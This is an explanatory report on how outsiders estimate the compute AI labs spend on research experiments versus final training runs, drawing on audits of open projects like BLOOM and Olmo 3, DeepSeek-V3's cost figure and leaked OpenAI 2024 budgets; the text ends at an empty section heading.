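# Measuring the compute AI labs spend on research experiments rather than final training runs

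## What experiment compute is and how it is counted

Companies that build large AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use very large numbers of specialised chips, whose processing capacity is called compute. Some of this compute is used to answer customers' requests, and the rest is used to make models. The best-known part of making a model is the final training run, which produces a named model. Before and during that run, developers also carry out many smaller runs only to learn things, such as whether a new dataset helps or whether a design that works in a small model still works in a large one. The compute used for these smaller runs is called experiment compute. Developers rarely disclose it, so outsiders have to estimate it.

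Economists and forecasters want to know how much compute labs spend on experiments because experiments are an input to software progress, the fall over time in the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability as algorithms, data and methods improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a threefold fall each year in its main calculation, so a capability that takes 10^24 arithmetic operations this year would take a third as many next year. Finding such savings takes ideas and experiments to test them. AI systems already do some of the thinking, and forecasts of AI-driven research depend heavily on how much a shortage of experiment compute would slow progress if AI did most of the thinking. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate this but lacked data on research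 compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every firm in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI. Many estimates of the returns to AI research leave out experiment compute.

### From first idea to release

Hugging Face, a company that builds and hosts open models, describes in detail in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) how it made SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The team started from a proven design and changed one component at a time to see what each change contributed, a kind of test called an ablation. The standard ablation trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 45 billion tokens, or word fragments, using eight Nvidia H100 chips for about a day and a half, roughly 290 chip-hours. For other ablations, the team trained the full-size model on 100 billion tokens, under 1% of the 11 trillion in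 the final run. When full-size tests are too expensive, developers use a smaller model. The team behind Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters, ran some of its ablations on a 3-billion-parameter model.

In Hugging Face's experience, a change that hurts a small model will hurt a large one too, while a change that helps needs a longer trial, closer to the final model, before developers can rely on it. Promising ideas therefore take more compute as they advance. Developers first run scaling trials, training the same recipe at several sizes to see whether the gain holds. They then do de-risking runs, which are smaller rehearsals of the planned final run. The notes in *GPT 4.5* record a member of the OpenAI team behind that model saying "we had a number of very large de-risking runs." Every trial also uses chip time for evaluation, which means running the new model on test questions. Hugging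 Face cut most of its benchmarks to 1,000 questions each to speed this up.

Other work uses compute without testing anything. Developers run existing models to write synthetic data, which is text for training the next model, and they train models that they never release. They also use compute on final runs that go wrong. Hugging Face, for example, restarted its main run after a trillion tokens because of a fault that had not shown up at small scale. Developers now also use their own models for research work, mostly writing code. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on what this costs relative to other research inputs, but they quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running models to write code for its own staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it cannot exceed 100%.

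The final training run comes next and has two phases, pre-training on a very large body of text and post-training, which shapes the model's behaviour and skills. After release, the lab runs the model for customers.

The boundary between experiments and final runs is not always clear. Mark Chen of OpenAI told Big Technology that the company's foundation models are "all experiments", and that training one often involves stopping, analysing what is going on and restarting. This process produces both knowledge and a product, so any rule for counting its compute will be somewhat arbitrary.

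### Experiment compute and non-final development compute

Development compute is all the compute that a developer uses to make models. Most sources call it research-and-development compute. Non-final development compute is development compute excluding the final training runs, and experiment compute is only one part of it.

| Use of compute | Where it belongs |
|---|---|
| Small trials, ablations, scaling trials, de-risking runs, and their evaluation | Experiment compute, and so also non-final development compute |
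| Synthetic data, failed attempts at a final run, unreleased models, AI agents doing research inside the lab | Non-final development compute only |
| Pre-training and post-training of a released model | Final training run |
| Answering customers' requests | Serving compute, outside development compute |

Some items could be classified differently. A team may train an unreleased model purely to learn from it, which makes the run an experiment, and debugging a failed run also teaches something. But experiment compute and total compute outside the final run do differ in practice, and the difference has been measured for SmolLM3. Pre-training the model took 437,760 chip-hours: 276,480 for the main run, 115,200 for ablations, and 46,080 for the restart and the debugging around it. Ablations were 26% of the total, and everything other than the main run was 37%. Counting that whole remainder as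 experiments would overstate the ablations by 40%, even in a small project with one model and few mishaps. A large developer's remainder also includes synthetic data, abandoned models and research agents, in proportions that nobody outside the company knows.

Most published figures for experiment compute nevertheless include everything except final training runs. The research institute Epoch AI writes in *Keeping up with the GPTs* that most compute spending at AI labs goes to experiments, but its breakdown of OpenAI's spending separates only final runs from everything else. Cunningham and colleagues likewise label the 90% of OpenAI's 2024 development compute that did not go to final runs "experimental compute", and add in the same table that its composition is unclear. Their models, however, separate experiments from the inference that runs automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability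 in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) makes the same distinction, but uses "compute" on its own to mean only the inference.

### Units, and the conversion to dollars

Compute can be counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which measure the arithmetic a run performs. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. Compute can also be counted in chip-hours, which measure how long a job occupies chips, whether or not they are doing useful work, or in dollars, which measure what the developer pays.

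H100-equivalents measure the size of a fleet with different types of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) calculates them by dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on that measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit measures a fleet's capacity but doesn't show what the fleet is doing.

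Outsiders usually know a released model's training FLOP, at least roughly, and a company's spending in dollars. To compare them they need a conversion, which Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, write out in this form:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Dividing a run's FLOP by the FLOP one chip performs in an hour gives the chip-hours it needs. The FLOP a chip performs in an hour is its peak rate per second, times 3,600, times utilisation, which is the fraction of the peak rate that the job achieves. An H100, or the H800 that Nvidia made for China, peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 25% utilisation, one chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP needs about 1.12 million chip-hours, or a thousand chips for 47 days. At $2 per chip-hour,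 which Epoch AI treats as the general market rate for an H100, the run costs about $2.2 million.

Neither utilisation nor price is known precisely. Denain and Wu allow 15% to 35% utilisation for pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. The same run costs $1.2 million at the highest utilisation and lowest price, and $5.6 million at the lowest utilisation and highest price. Utilisation is lower and less certain for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training in which the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing the attempts leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity unused. Denain and Wu's main text gives 5% to 20% utilisation for reinforcement learning, while their appendix gives 1% to 10%. At $2 an hour, 10^24 FLOP would cost $11 million at 5% utilisation and $56 million at 1%. This makes it harder for outsiders to estimate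 the cost of models that owe more of their ability to reinforcement learning.

### Why the unit changes the answer

Engineers tune a final run for weeks so that the chips stay busy. During experiments, the developer also pays for chips through waits between runs, crashed jobs and debugging. For this reason, Denain and Wu warn that their percentages are shares of spending, and that the non-final part may use fewer FLOP than its cost suggests.

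Final runs' share of spending can differ greatly from their share of FLOP. Suppose a developer rents 10 million chip-hours at one price, and uses 2 million on final runs at 30% utilisation and 8 million on experiments at 15%. Final runs account for 20% of the spending but a third of the FLOP, because each of their hours yields twice as many FLOP. If s is the final runs' share of spending, and u_f and u_e are the utilisation of final runs and of experiments, then the final runs' share of FLOP is s·u_f / (s·u_f + (1 − s)·u_e). The two shares are equal only when u_f equals u_e. The FLOP share can also be the smaller of the two. If final runs were mostly reinforcement learning and averaged 10% utilisation, they would account for 14% of the FLOP and still 20% of the spending.

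Frontier developers publish no logs, so it is hard to establish how much lower utilisation is in experiments. The closest recent evidence is from Japan. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) analysed a cluster of 800 H100s that a single project used to adapt two language models to medicine. The median job on 17 to 32 machines, with eight chips each, kept its chips busy 98.4% of the time. The median was 23.4% for jobs on one machine and 17.7% for jobs on two. These percentages count all the time in which a chip was doing any work, which is a looser standard than utilisation in the cost formula; benchmark training runs on the same cluster reached only 36% to 41% of peak arithmetic speed.

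The wide gap between large and small jobs does not carry over directly to experiments at a frontier lab. Many of the small jobs were data preparation and evaluation, which rely mostly on ordinary processors and storage. Single-machine jobs took 1.8% of total chip time, so their idle time hardly affected the cluster as a whole.

Older logs mostly show the same pattern. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports median chip activity of 99% in one cluster built for language models, but long idle periods in evaluation jobs. *Horizontally Fused Training Array* (2021) describes repeated single-chip tuning jobs at the Vector Institute, a Canadian research body, many of which left their chips badly under-used. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (2019) provides a counter-example from before large language models.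 In the Microsoft cluster it covers, jobs on 16 chips had the lowest utilisation of any size, at about 40%. Large jobs run efficiently only if someone has optimised them. Experiments probably account for a larger share of dollars than of FLOP, but nobody has measured the difference at a large lab.

### The subtraction method

Since developers do not report their experiments, most estimates reach them by elimination:

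non-final development compute = total compute − serving compute − final training runs

The first two terms come from accounts, leaks or company statements. Epoch AI sorts the spending of several companies into research-and-development compute, other compute, staff and everything else. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's compute in 2025 at roughly half development and half serving. To calculate the third term, the analyst lists the models the company released, estimates the FLOP that went into each, converts FLOP to dollars with the formula above and adds up the results. Because spending comes before release, Denain and Wu match each period of spending to the models released one quarter later. If a company released both a base model and a refined version of it, they count the base model's training once.

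A company's own labels are little help with the last step. OpenAI's 2024 figures listed "training" and "research" separately, but Epoch AI could not tell how the company distinguished them, so it combined the two and estimated that final runs took about a tenth of the total.

Errors in the three terms have different effects. If a developer has 100 units of compute, of which 40 serve customers and 6 go to final runs, 54 remain. If final runs actually used 12 units, the remainder falls to 48, but the final-run share of development compute doubles from 10% to 20%. An error of 10 units in serving changes the remainder more, to 44 or 64, but leaves the final-run share between 8.6% and 12%. An estimate of a small final-run share can therefore be off by a factor of two without changing the conclusion that most development compute went elsewhere. The remainder also includes whatever the analyst overlooks,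 such as idle chips and the final run of any released model missing from the list.

The result is also a share of compute, not of research budgets, which include salaries. Cunningham and colleagues point out that their growth model requires the share of total research spending, which the published compute shares do not provide.

If a developer opens its logs, no one has to estimate experiment compute by subtraction, but someone still has to sort the jobs. On the Japanese cluster, Konishi and colleagues found that failed jobs took 0.3% of chip time and jobs that users cancelled took 73.5%. The engineers had set a high limit on training steps and stopped each run once it had converged or no longer looked worth continuing, so the cancelled jobs include both successful and abandoned runs.

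## 2019 to early 2025: audits of open projects, and cost figures that stopped at the final run

In *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) published the first log of all the computing used to develop one language model. They were worried about energy use and knew of no earlier analysis of this kind. The log drew on the records of a model that Strubell had built with colleagues the year before. Over the next six years, other developers published their own counts. Analysts who wanted to estimate the cost of OpenAI's or Google's models had no such records, so they either applied ratios from the open projects or counted only the final run.

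### One model and 4,789 jobs

The model was LISA (Linguistically-Informed Self-Attention), which labels the grammatical structure of a sentence and identifies who did what to whom. Over 172 days, the team ran 123 searches for good hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training starts. These searches involved 4,789 jobs, which lasted from three minutes, for a job that crashed, to nine days. Together they took 239,942 chip-hours, equivalent to about 60 chips running continuously for the whole period.

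A single training run of LISA took 120 chip-hours. The project therefore used about 2,000 times the compute of one training run, so the final run accounted for about 0.05% of the total. At the cloud prices of the time, one training run cost $52 to $175, tuning the model for a new dataset (24 jobs, by Strubell and colleagues' estimate) cost $1,238 to $4,205, and the whole project cost $103,000 to $350,000.

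The ratio is so high largely because the final run was small. One chip could train LISA in five days, so each extra trial took very little compute. Nobody could do 2,000 repeats of a run that occupies thousands of chips for months.

Strubell and colleagues also priced a neural architecture search, in which a program tries out very many model designs. They estimated this second figure from the 979 million training steps that the search's developers had reported, not from a log, by calculating how long those steps would take on particular chips. The search would cost between $0.9 million and $3.2 million on machines with eight Nvidia P100s, but $44,000 to $147,000 on one of Google's own TPU chips. The choice of hardware therefore changes the estimate about twentyfold, a source of error that a log of actual chip-hours avoids.

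### Facebook's fleet

*Sustainable AI* (Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, 2021) covered a whole company rather than one model. It reported that Facebook divided the power capacity of its AI infrastructure roughly 10% to experimentation, 20% to training and 70% to inference. Excluding inference, experimentation had about a third of the capacity.

These categories do not match those of a lab that releases language models. At Facebook, an idea moved from experimentation to training once it looked promising, and engineers then tuned it further on production data. A language-model lab would count that tuning as experimentation. Facebook also retrained its models often, hourly for some search models and weekly for translation. A lab that releases a new model every few months has no equivalent to this retraining. Both differences make experimentation look smaller at Facebook than it would under a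 language-model lab's categories. The split also describes capacity set aside for each purpose, which may differ from the work the chips did.

Facebook's experiments were mostly small. Half of those on its research cluster used 1.5 chip-days or less and 99% used 24 or less, although a few models with a trillion parameters needed more than 500. The median production training job used about three chip-days, and the largest 1% used 125 or more. Many of the production models ranked and recommended content, so the company had many modest training jobs rather than a single dominant run like that of a large language model.

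### BLOOM

BLOOM was such a model, with 176 billion parameters. BigScience, a large research collaboration, trained it on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer, and reported the whole project's emissions in *BLOOM* (2022). The final training run accounted for about 37% of the emissions from computing, and intermediate training runs, model evaluation and similar work accounted for the other 63%. If emissions were proportional to compute, the project used about 1.7 units of compute elsewhere for each unit in the final run. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat published the full carbon audit in a separate paper.

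The BLOOM team compared this with OPT-175B, an open model that Meta (formerly Facebook) built to try to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3. OPT's developers had written that experiments, baselines and ablations made their total footprint "roughly 2 times higher", and the BLOOM team called its own overhead slightly smaller. BLOOM's total was 2.7 times its final run, so that is true only if OPT's total was about three times its final run, which would make the final run about 33% of the total. Other readers have taken the phrase to mean twice, which would make it about 50%.

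### The OLMo models, counted twice

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit that releases its models with their data and code, has produced the most detailed audits. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) audited the institute's OLMo series, whose largest model then had 13 billion parameters. During each run, they measured the power drawn by one machine's chips several times a second, then multiplied the result by the number of machines.

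Development took 813 runs, 680,000 chip-hours and 459 megawatt-hours of electricity. These runs tested ways to stabilize training, initial parameter values, data mixtures, and recipes for mid-training, a late phase of pre-training on selected data. The final runs used 913 megawatt-hours, so development used about half as much electricity as final training, or about a third of the total. About 70% of development's environmental impact came from experiments on the two largest models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters.

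The list of final runs includes six models that the institute trained only for internal experiments and never released. Together they used 84 megawatt-hours. Counting them as development raises development's share from a third to 40%.

Morrison and colleagues found that the footprint of development was half that of *final training*, but later papers have tended to overstate this result. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which leaves development runs out of its own estimates, cites their work for the claim that such runs can make up at least half of the *total* footprint. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) make the same mistake about Morrison's earlier work in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, and so understate how much has changed since.

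Their 2026 audit covers Olmo 3, two models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. The institute released each in one version that follows instructions and another that reasons at length before answering. The project used 8.34 million chip-hours. Final runs took 1.49 million of these, or 17.8%, and the rest went to hyperparameter searches, data experiments, ablations and failed runs.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | Development, thousand chip-hours | Final runs, thousand chip-hours | Development share |
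|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,790 | 1,285 | 68.5% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2,419 | 62 | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 278 | 21 | 92.9% |
| Training on preferences between answers | 65 | 2 | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,297 | 115 | 91.8% |
| All stages | 6,850 | 1,485 | 82.2% |

The count leaves out the 4.9 million chip-hours the institute used to generate synthetic data on a different supercomputer. Those hours can't be added to the others because that machine's AMD chips are too different from H100s, but emissions allow a rough comparison. The audit attributes 647 tonnes of carbon dioxide to final runs, 2,757 to development and 675 to data generation, so the final runs' share falls to about 16% once data generation is included.

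Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth in development to the number of stages in a modern pipeline, since each stage has its own choices to test. Their figures only partly support this. The three post-training stages account for 24% of development hours. Excluding those stages, development would still make up 79% of the total, and the earlier audit had also counted experiments on mid-training and data mixtures. Most of the growth came from far more experimenting with pre-training and data.

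In absolute terms, development compute rose tenfold, from 0.68 million to 6.85 million chip-hours, while compute for final runs rose only by about half, from roughly 0.97 million to 1.49 million. The earlier final-run figure may omit one model that the institute trained on another supercomputer. The earlier final runs also produced seven released models that drew on the same experiments, while Olmo 3 had two base models. An institute's development share can therefore change a great deal from one generation of models to the next, depending on how much it experiments and how many models it makes from the results.

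The hours also overstate the arithmetic done in development. In reinforcement learning, the chips that updated the reasoning models stood idle about 75% of the time, waiting for other chips to produce attempts. Counting operations instead of hours would narrow the gap between development and final runs, because poorly used hours yield fewer operations, although Morrison and colleagues write that low utilisation in development would widen it.

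### A multiplier for frontier models

Frontier developers published nothing like this, so the best-known estimates of their costs covered only the final run. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, priced 41 models, each among the ten that had used the most training compute when it came out. They charged each run for the value that its hardware lost while the run lasted:

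cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours / 8,760 × r ln 10

The term r is the rate at which hardware loses value as newer chips improve. Cottier and colleagues set it at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so r ln 10 is about 0.32. With 8,760 hours in a year, a chip worth $30,000, including its share of the server and network, therefore costs about $1.10 an hour. They then added the cost of electricity. By this method, the final training run cost $40 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and $30 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and the cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Using cloud rental prices instead gave a similar growth rate but costs about twice as high.

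None of those figures includes experiments. For only four models (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), Cottier and colleagues multiplied the chip-hours of the final run by a factor to cover experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and fine-tuning. They gave the factor a median of 2.2 and a 90% interval of 1.2 to 4. At the median, the final run accounts for 45% of total chip-hours; across the interval, its share ranges from 83% down to 25%. The factor raised the estimated hardware cost of GPT-4 to about $90 million.

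Cottier and colleagues drew on four sources for the factor. GPT-3's smaller versions used 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, about 14% as much as the main run, so the factor is at least 1.14, since OpenAI's other experiments are unknown. Facebook's split of one part experimentation to two parts training gives 1.5. BLOOM gives 2.7. For OPT, they quote the "roughly 2x higher" estimate to support a median near 2, apparently taking it to mean twice. They did not use the LISA log.

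The upper end of the interval had the least evidence. Cottier and colleagues thought a developer might plausibly need several large experiments before the final run, and wrote "say, 4x", but no project in their evidence reached that factor. Two years later, Olmo 3's total was 5.6 times the total for its final runs. OpenAI's 2024 spending implied that final runs made up about 10% of the total, which is a factor of about 10.

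Cottier and colleagues wrote that they needed more data on how developers work before they could recommend the approach as the default. They could check the final-run estimates better than the factor, because BLOOM's funding was public. If the grant of about $3 million paid for the whole project, and the final run used 37.24% of the energy, as Luccioni and colleagues had found, the final run cost about $1.2 million. That is between Cottier and colleagues' estimates of $0.8 million from hardware values and $2 million from cloud prices.

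The headline growth rate therefore describes compute for final runs. Total development compute would grow at the same rate if the final-run share stayed constant, but that share changed at the Allen Institute.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its V3 model in December 2024 with an unusually exact account of the cost. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. Extending the length of text the model could handle took another 119,000 chip-hours, and post-training took 5,000. The total of 2.788 million chip-hours comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour.

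DeepSeek's staff stated immediately after giving the figure that it covered only the official training of V3, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". They calculated the price of this final training run in much the same way as a cloud-price estimate of GPT-4's final run.

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and V3's reported cost became famous, with many people taking it to be what DeepSeek had spent to reach the frontier. Research papers continued to repeat the figure without noting that it covered only the final run. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey from that March, gives V3's cost as approximately $5.5 million. *LLMs4All* (2025), from September, compares $5.6 million for V3 with $50 million to $100 million for GPT-4 and concludes that V3 was much more cost-efficient. That comparison is sound only if the GPT-4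 figure also stops at the final run. The range alone doesn't settle this, because Cottier and colleagues estimate $40 million for GPT-4's final run and $90 million for the hardware behind its whole development, both close to that range.

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) mentions that some people doubted DeepSeek's figures, but the reported hours look plausible. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas to a model of V3's size and estimates about 2.5 million chip-hours, against the 2.8 million reported. Its dollar figure is lower, at $2.9 million, because it assumes cheaper chips.

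A simpler calculation also supports the report. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token, so pre-training needed about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Doing that in 2.664 million hours requires about 35% of an H800's peak 16-bit rate, which is good but believable, especially as DeepSeek did part of the work in a faster 8-bit format.

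Neither check covers what DeepSeek spent before the run began. The figure could be accurate and still leave out most of the cost of making V3, so the critics who doubted the hours were mostly questioning the wrong thing.

The omission also affects what people conclude about progress in AI. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares V3's 2.788 million chip-hours with the 30.84 million that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that performed no better. Both figures cover only final training, so the comparison is fair, and V3 did need about a tenth of the hours. The paper also suggests that better algorithms could keep raising capabilities even if growth in compute stopped. But DeepSeek had to find and test the algorithms behind V3, and its report excludes the compute it used to do so. V3's figure therefore measures only the compute needed to train the model once those algorithms were known.

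Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how much the company spent on compute for V3 beyond the final run. The median factor from Cottier and colleagues would put V3's development compute at about $12 million, with an interval of $7 million to $22 million. Olmo 3's ratio would put it at $31 million. These are guesses based on how other organisations divide their compute, and none of them includes salaries.

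*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute, cites DeepSeek's figure as an example of reducing a project to one dollar amount, and reports elapsed time instead because, it says, this gives a more representative view of the resources involved. It still prices the 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, but warns that the schedule reflects applying the team's best recipe and leaves no room for research ideas that could have lengthened it. The compute for the whole Olmo 3 project is also on record. Morrison and colleagues counted 8.34 million chip-hours, which would come to $16.7 million at the same rate, about six times as much, though that total also includes the smaller model.

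*Olmo 3* also shows how the compute used for experiments adds up. The team tried four learning rates, a setting that controls how far each training step changes the model, when fine-tuning the 32-billion-parameter model on example answers. Each trial used 256 chips for 36 hours, so choosing this one setting for one stage of training took about 37,000 chip-hours.

### Whether the ratios carry over to frontier labs

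| Project | Unit | Development per unit of final training | Final-run share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISA (2018) | Chip-hours | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Facebook's fleet (2021) | Power capacity | 0.5 | 67%, including retraining |
| BLOOM (2022) | Emissions | 1.7 | 37% |
| OLMo series (2025) | Electricity | 0.5 to 0.7 | 60% to 67% |
| Olmo 3 (2026) | Chip-hours | 4.6 | 18% |

Hugging Face's SmolLM3 falls near the middle, at 63% for pre-training. Excluding LISA, the evidence up to early 2025 suggested that final runs took between a third and two thirds of development compute. An analyst in 2024 could reasonably have assumed a share of about half for a frontier lab, though there were already reasons to expect a smaller one.

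Open projects often start from recipes that others paid to develop. OPT was an attempt to replicate GPT-3, and most of the OLMo models that Morrison and colleagues audited in 2025 had an architecture similar to that of Meta's Llama. A team that starts with a proven design can limit itself to checking data and settings, while a frontier lab has to test ideas that may fail. Open developers can later adopt the successful ideas at little cost.

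The audits also cover less than a company's accounts. An auditor of an open project starts with a released model and counts the runs that led to it, which may leave out research that led nowhere and work on models that are still years away. A company's compute bill includes all of this, along with any other research, such as video or robotics. A lab could run its language-model projects exactly as the BLOOM team did and still spend a smaller share of its total compute on final runs.

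The share of compute that goes to final runs also depends on how a lab uses its chips for the rest of the year. Suppose a lab keeps a research fleet busy all year, and its final runs occupy half of that fleet for three months. Final runs then take 12.5% of the year's development compute, whatever the ratio of experiments to final training within any one project. A smaller group that rents a cluster or gets an allocation on a public supercomputer for a single model has no such fleet to keep busy.

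The main counterargument is that final runs at the frontier are enormous, and their share would rise with scale if the cost of small-scale tests grew more slowly than the cost of the final run. The difference between LISA and the large language models fits this argument. But Olmo 3 was larger than the earlier OLMo models and had a much lower final-run share. Size alone does not determine the share, because developers can spend a larger budget on more experiments as easily as on a longer final run.

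Morrison and colleagues note that Olmo 3's development share of 82% falls within the range that Denain and Wu later estimated from the finances of three AI companies. They suggest that such a share is typical of modern language-model development. One non-profit's project is weak evidence for a claim about the whole industry, and the same institute's figures from a year earlier would have pointed to a share of a third. The figures also don't measure quite the same thing, since Olmo 3's covers the runs behind two models and the companies' cover everything they spent on development.

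## 2024 and 2025: leaked OpenAI budgets and the first breakdown of a frontier lab

In September 2024 OpenAI gave potential investors financial documents. Journalists at The New York Times and The Information saw them and reported how much the company expected to spend on compute that year. Epoch AI later produced the first breakdown of a frontier lab's development compute by combining those figures with its own estimates of the training costs of OpenAI's released models. Final training runs accounted for about 10% of that compute, well below the third to two thirds suggested by most of the open projects.

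### The figures in the investor documents

*OpenAI sees $5 billion loss in 2024 and soaring sales* (Ma, 2024) reported that OpenAI expected revenue of $3.7 billion and a loss of about $5 billion that year. For compute spending, Epoch AI used figures from press reports of $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference, and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'". OpenAI owned almost no AI chips in 2024 and rented its capacity from Microsoft, so these figures cover nearly all the compute it used.

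Amortising a cost means spreading it over several years in the accounts, so the $1 billion for research could be one year's share of a larger bill. The reports did not give the number of years. Epoch AI assumed two, which doubles research compute to $2 billion and brings development compute to $5 billion. On these figures, development took almost three quarters of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024, and serving customers took the rest.

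Doubling the charge also assumes that all of it came from compute OpenAI bought in 2024, but an amortised charge normally includes a share of earlier years' bills. If OpenAI spent half as much on research compute in 2023 as in 2024, and spread both bills over two years, the 2024 bill was only $1.33 billion and development compute was about $4.3 billion.

### The cost of the final runs

Epoch AI then listed the models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025. By far the most expensive was GPT-4.5. Epoch AI knew more about the chips and the time this run took than about its FLOP, so it skipped the FLOP-to-dollar formula and multiplied chips, hours and price directly:

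| Input for GPT-4.5 | Low (10th percentile) | High (90th percentile) | Geometric midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The number of chips comes from a third-party estimate and from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. Epoch AI thinks the run began in May 2024 and ended in September. The geometric midpoint is the square root of the product of the low and high values, and it suits ranges whose high value is a multiple of the low one. Multiplying the three midpoints together, and then by 24 hours a day, gives about $390 million.

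The run would cost $130 million with all three inputs at their low values and $1.19 billion with all three at their high values. The three inputs are unlikely to all be that far off in the same direction. If their errors are independent, there is roughly an 80% chance that the cost was between $200 million and $750 million.

For the other models, Epoch AI estimated ranges of FLOP and converted them to dollars. The table below converts the midpoint of each range, at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. It assumes three of the five reasoning models started from GPT-4o and two from GPT-4o mini, and it counts three updates of GPT-4o, the number Epoch AI names as examples.

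| Model | Epoch AI's range for training compute | Cost at the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | From chips, days and price | $390 million |
| GPT-4o | 1 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP | $50 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | $7 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video generator | 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP | $22 million |
| Five reasoning models of the o-series | 1% to 30% of the base model's compute, each | $9 million |
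| Updates of GPT-4o for images, search and computer use | 1% to 100% of GPT-4o's compute, each | $15 million |

The total is a little under $500 million. Denain and Wu also estimate it at about $500 million, or roughly 10% of the $5 billion.

### How far the share could move

Final runs were a small share of development compute whether or not OpenAI amortised the $1 billion for research. If that was the full cost for 2024, development compute was $4 billion and final runs were 12.5% of it. If it was one year's portion of a cost spread over three years, development compute was $6 billion and the share falls to about 8%. Even without the research line, final runs would be only 17% of the $3 billion for training.

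The estimate of the final runs could be wrong by more than that. The final runs would have to cost $2.5 billion, five times the estimate, to account for half of development compute. If the other models' costs are right, GPT-4.5 alone would have to cost $2.4 billion to reach that total, twice what it would cost with all three of its inputs at their high values. If every model is at the high end of its range and a chip-hour costs $3, the final runs still total about $2.4 billion, or 48% of development compute.

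That last calculation assumes 25% utilisation, which is too high for the reasoning models because OpenAI trained them with reinforcement learning. At 5% utilisation, the five o-series models would cost $45 million instead of $9 million. At 1%, the lowest rate that Denain and Wu consider, they would cost about $225 million, and the final-run share would rise to 14%. Low utilisation would matter much more for a lab that spent most of its final-run compute on reinforcement learning, but OpenAI's largest run in 2024 was pre-training.

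The price per chip-hour may also be too high. *AI Leadership Makes for a Difficult Balance Sheet*, a summary of press reports from mid-2024, puts Microsoft's charge to OpenAI at about $10.30 an hour for a server with eight chips, or $1.29 per chip, which is below Epoch AI's range. That price may have been for an older chip than the H100. If it applied to the H100s, the final runs cost about $300 million and their share was 6%.

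Epoch AI has used different figures for GPT-4.5. In an article on GPT-5, it illustrated an argument with a pre-training cost of around $200 million, but added in a note that it expected the cost to be slightly below the roughly $500 million for xAI's Grok 4. Using $200 million and $500 million in the breakdown gives shares of 6% and 12%.

### What the remaining $4.5 billion paid for

Epoch AI can therefore be fairly confident that most of the money did not go to final runs of released models, but it has much less evidence about where the money did go. In its list of the year's best findings, it titled this one "Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments", though the $4.5 billion also includes synthetic data, idle chips, and models that OpenAI trained and did not release. Experiments made up more than half of the $5 billion only if those other uses cost less than $2 billion, and nobody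 outside OpenAI knows whether they did.

Unreleased models could noticeably change the final-run share. If OpenAI trained and then abandoned another model as expensive as GPT-4.5 in 2024, that run used about 8% of development compute, and counting it as a final run would raise the final-run share to about 18%. A regulator who wants to know how much compute goes into very large runs would count it that way, while an economist who wants to know how much compute OpenAI used to learn how to build models might leave it with the experiments.

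The breakdown also combines basic research with work on products. The $4.5 billion could include both a test of a new architecture and a test of whether a change makes ChatGPT's answers more polite. The separate lines for research and training can't be used to distinguish the two kinds of work, since OpenAI's definitions are unknown. This doesn't affect the comparison between final runs and everything else, but the remainder may overstate spending on research that makes future models better, because some of the product work may have contributed little to that.

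### The timing and the missing inference

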